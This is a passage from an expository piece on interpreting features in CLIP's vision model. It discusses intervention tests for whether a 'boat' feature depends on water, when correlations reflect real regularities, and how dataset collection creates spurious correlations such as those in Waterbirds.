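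One of their examples is a "roaring face" feature in CLIP. The feature needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth, but a map of its activity didn't show this. In the boat example, the same test might show that a feature active over the hull depends on patches of water below it.

An intervention is most convincing when researchers predict its effect in advance. The earlier test on a blue jay partly met this standard, since suppressing "blue feathers" changed the answer to a similar bird without the blue. Researchers could predict that suppressing the boat feature will lower the "boat" score equally on water and on a street, and leave the "lake" and "beach" scores unchanged. If the "lake" score also falls, the feature probably carries information about water. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) propose measures of how precisely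 a feature changes CLIP's output, which could help with such tests.

### When the correlation is also true of the world

A model can rely on correlations and still represent the world, though these tests can give the impression that it must do one or the other. Boats are usually on water in the world as well as in photographs, so a model that links the two has learned something true. Recognising anything depends on regularities of this kind. "Wheel" helps to predict "bus" because buses have wheels, and the model learns this from the same sort of statistics that connect boats with water.

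Using the surroundings can also be reasonable. Suppose one photograph in ten contains a boat and water appears at the rates in the invented example. Among 1,000 photographs, 95 show a boat and water, and 45 show water without a boat, so finding water raises the probability of a boat from 10% to 68%. If spray hides the boat, the water is the model's best evidence that a boat is there.

A graph of scene structure should contain links of this kind. A model can use them and still satisfy the fourth premise, as long as it also represents a boat as a boat when the usual surroundings are missing.

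A crossed design can test this too. If a model uses water as evidence of a boat, adding water should raise the activation less when the boat is in plain view. In the invented example, adding water raises the activation by 0.4 when there is no boat and by 0.6 when there is one, which is the opposite of the expected pattern.

Suppose a second feature has activations of 0.9 for a boat on water, 0.8 for a boat on a street, 0.3 for water alone and 0.1 for neither. Water raises the activation by 0.2 when there is no boat and by 0.1 when there is one. "Boat" would be a fair name for this feature even though it isn't completely independent of water. If we required strict independence, we would have to reject it, along with many human judgements that depend on context. A model that contains the first feature may also contain the second, so finding one feature that mixes boats with water doesn't show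 that the model cannot separate them.

The objection has less force when the regularity comes from how people take or collect photographs. Hummingbirds visit feeders, but photographers also wait beside feeders, so the share of hummingbird photographs that include a feeder is a poor guide to where the birds spend their time. In the Waterbirds dataset, the link between waterbirds and water is real, but the people who built the dataset chose how strong it would be in the training images. A model can't determine from one collection which regularities would persist in another. Researchers can compare collections made in different ways, such as tourists' photographs and images from automatic wildlife cameras.

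Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task. Graffiti is poor evidence that something is a freight car, but reasonable evidence that a freight car has stood unattended. Ablating every concept for the land behind a waterbird may help a model name the bird, but make it impossible to name the place. A graph meant to show how the model represents the whole scene should include both the bird and the land, and should still show the bird when the land changes.
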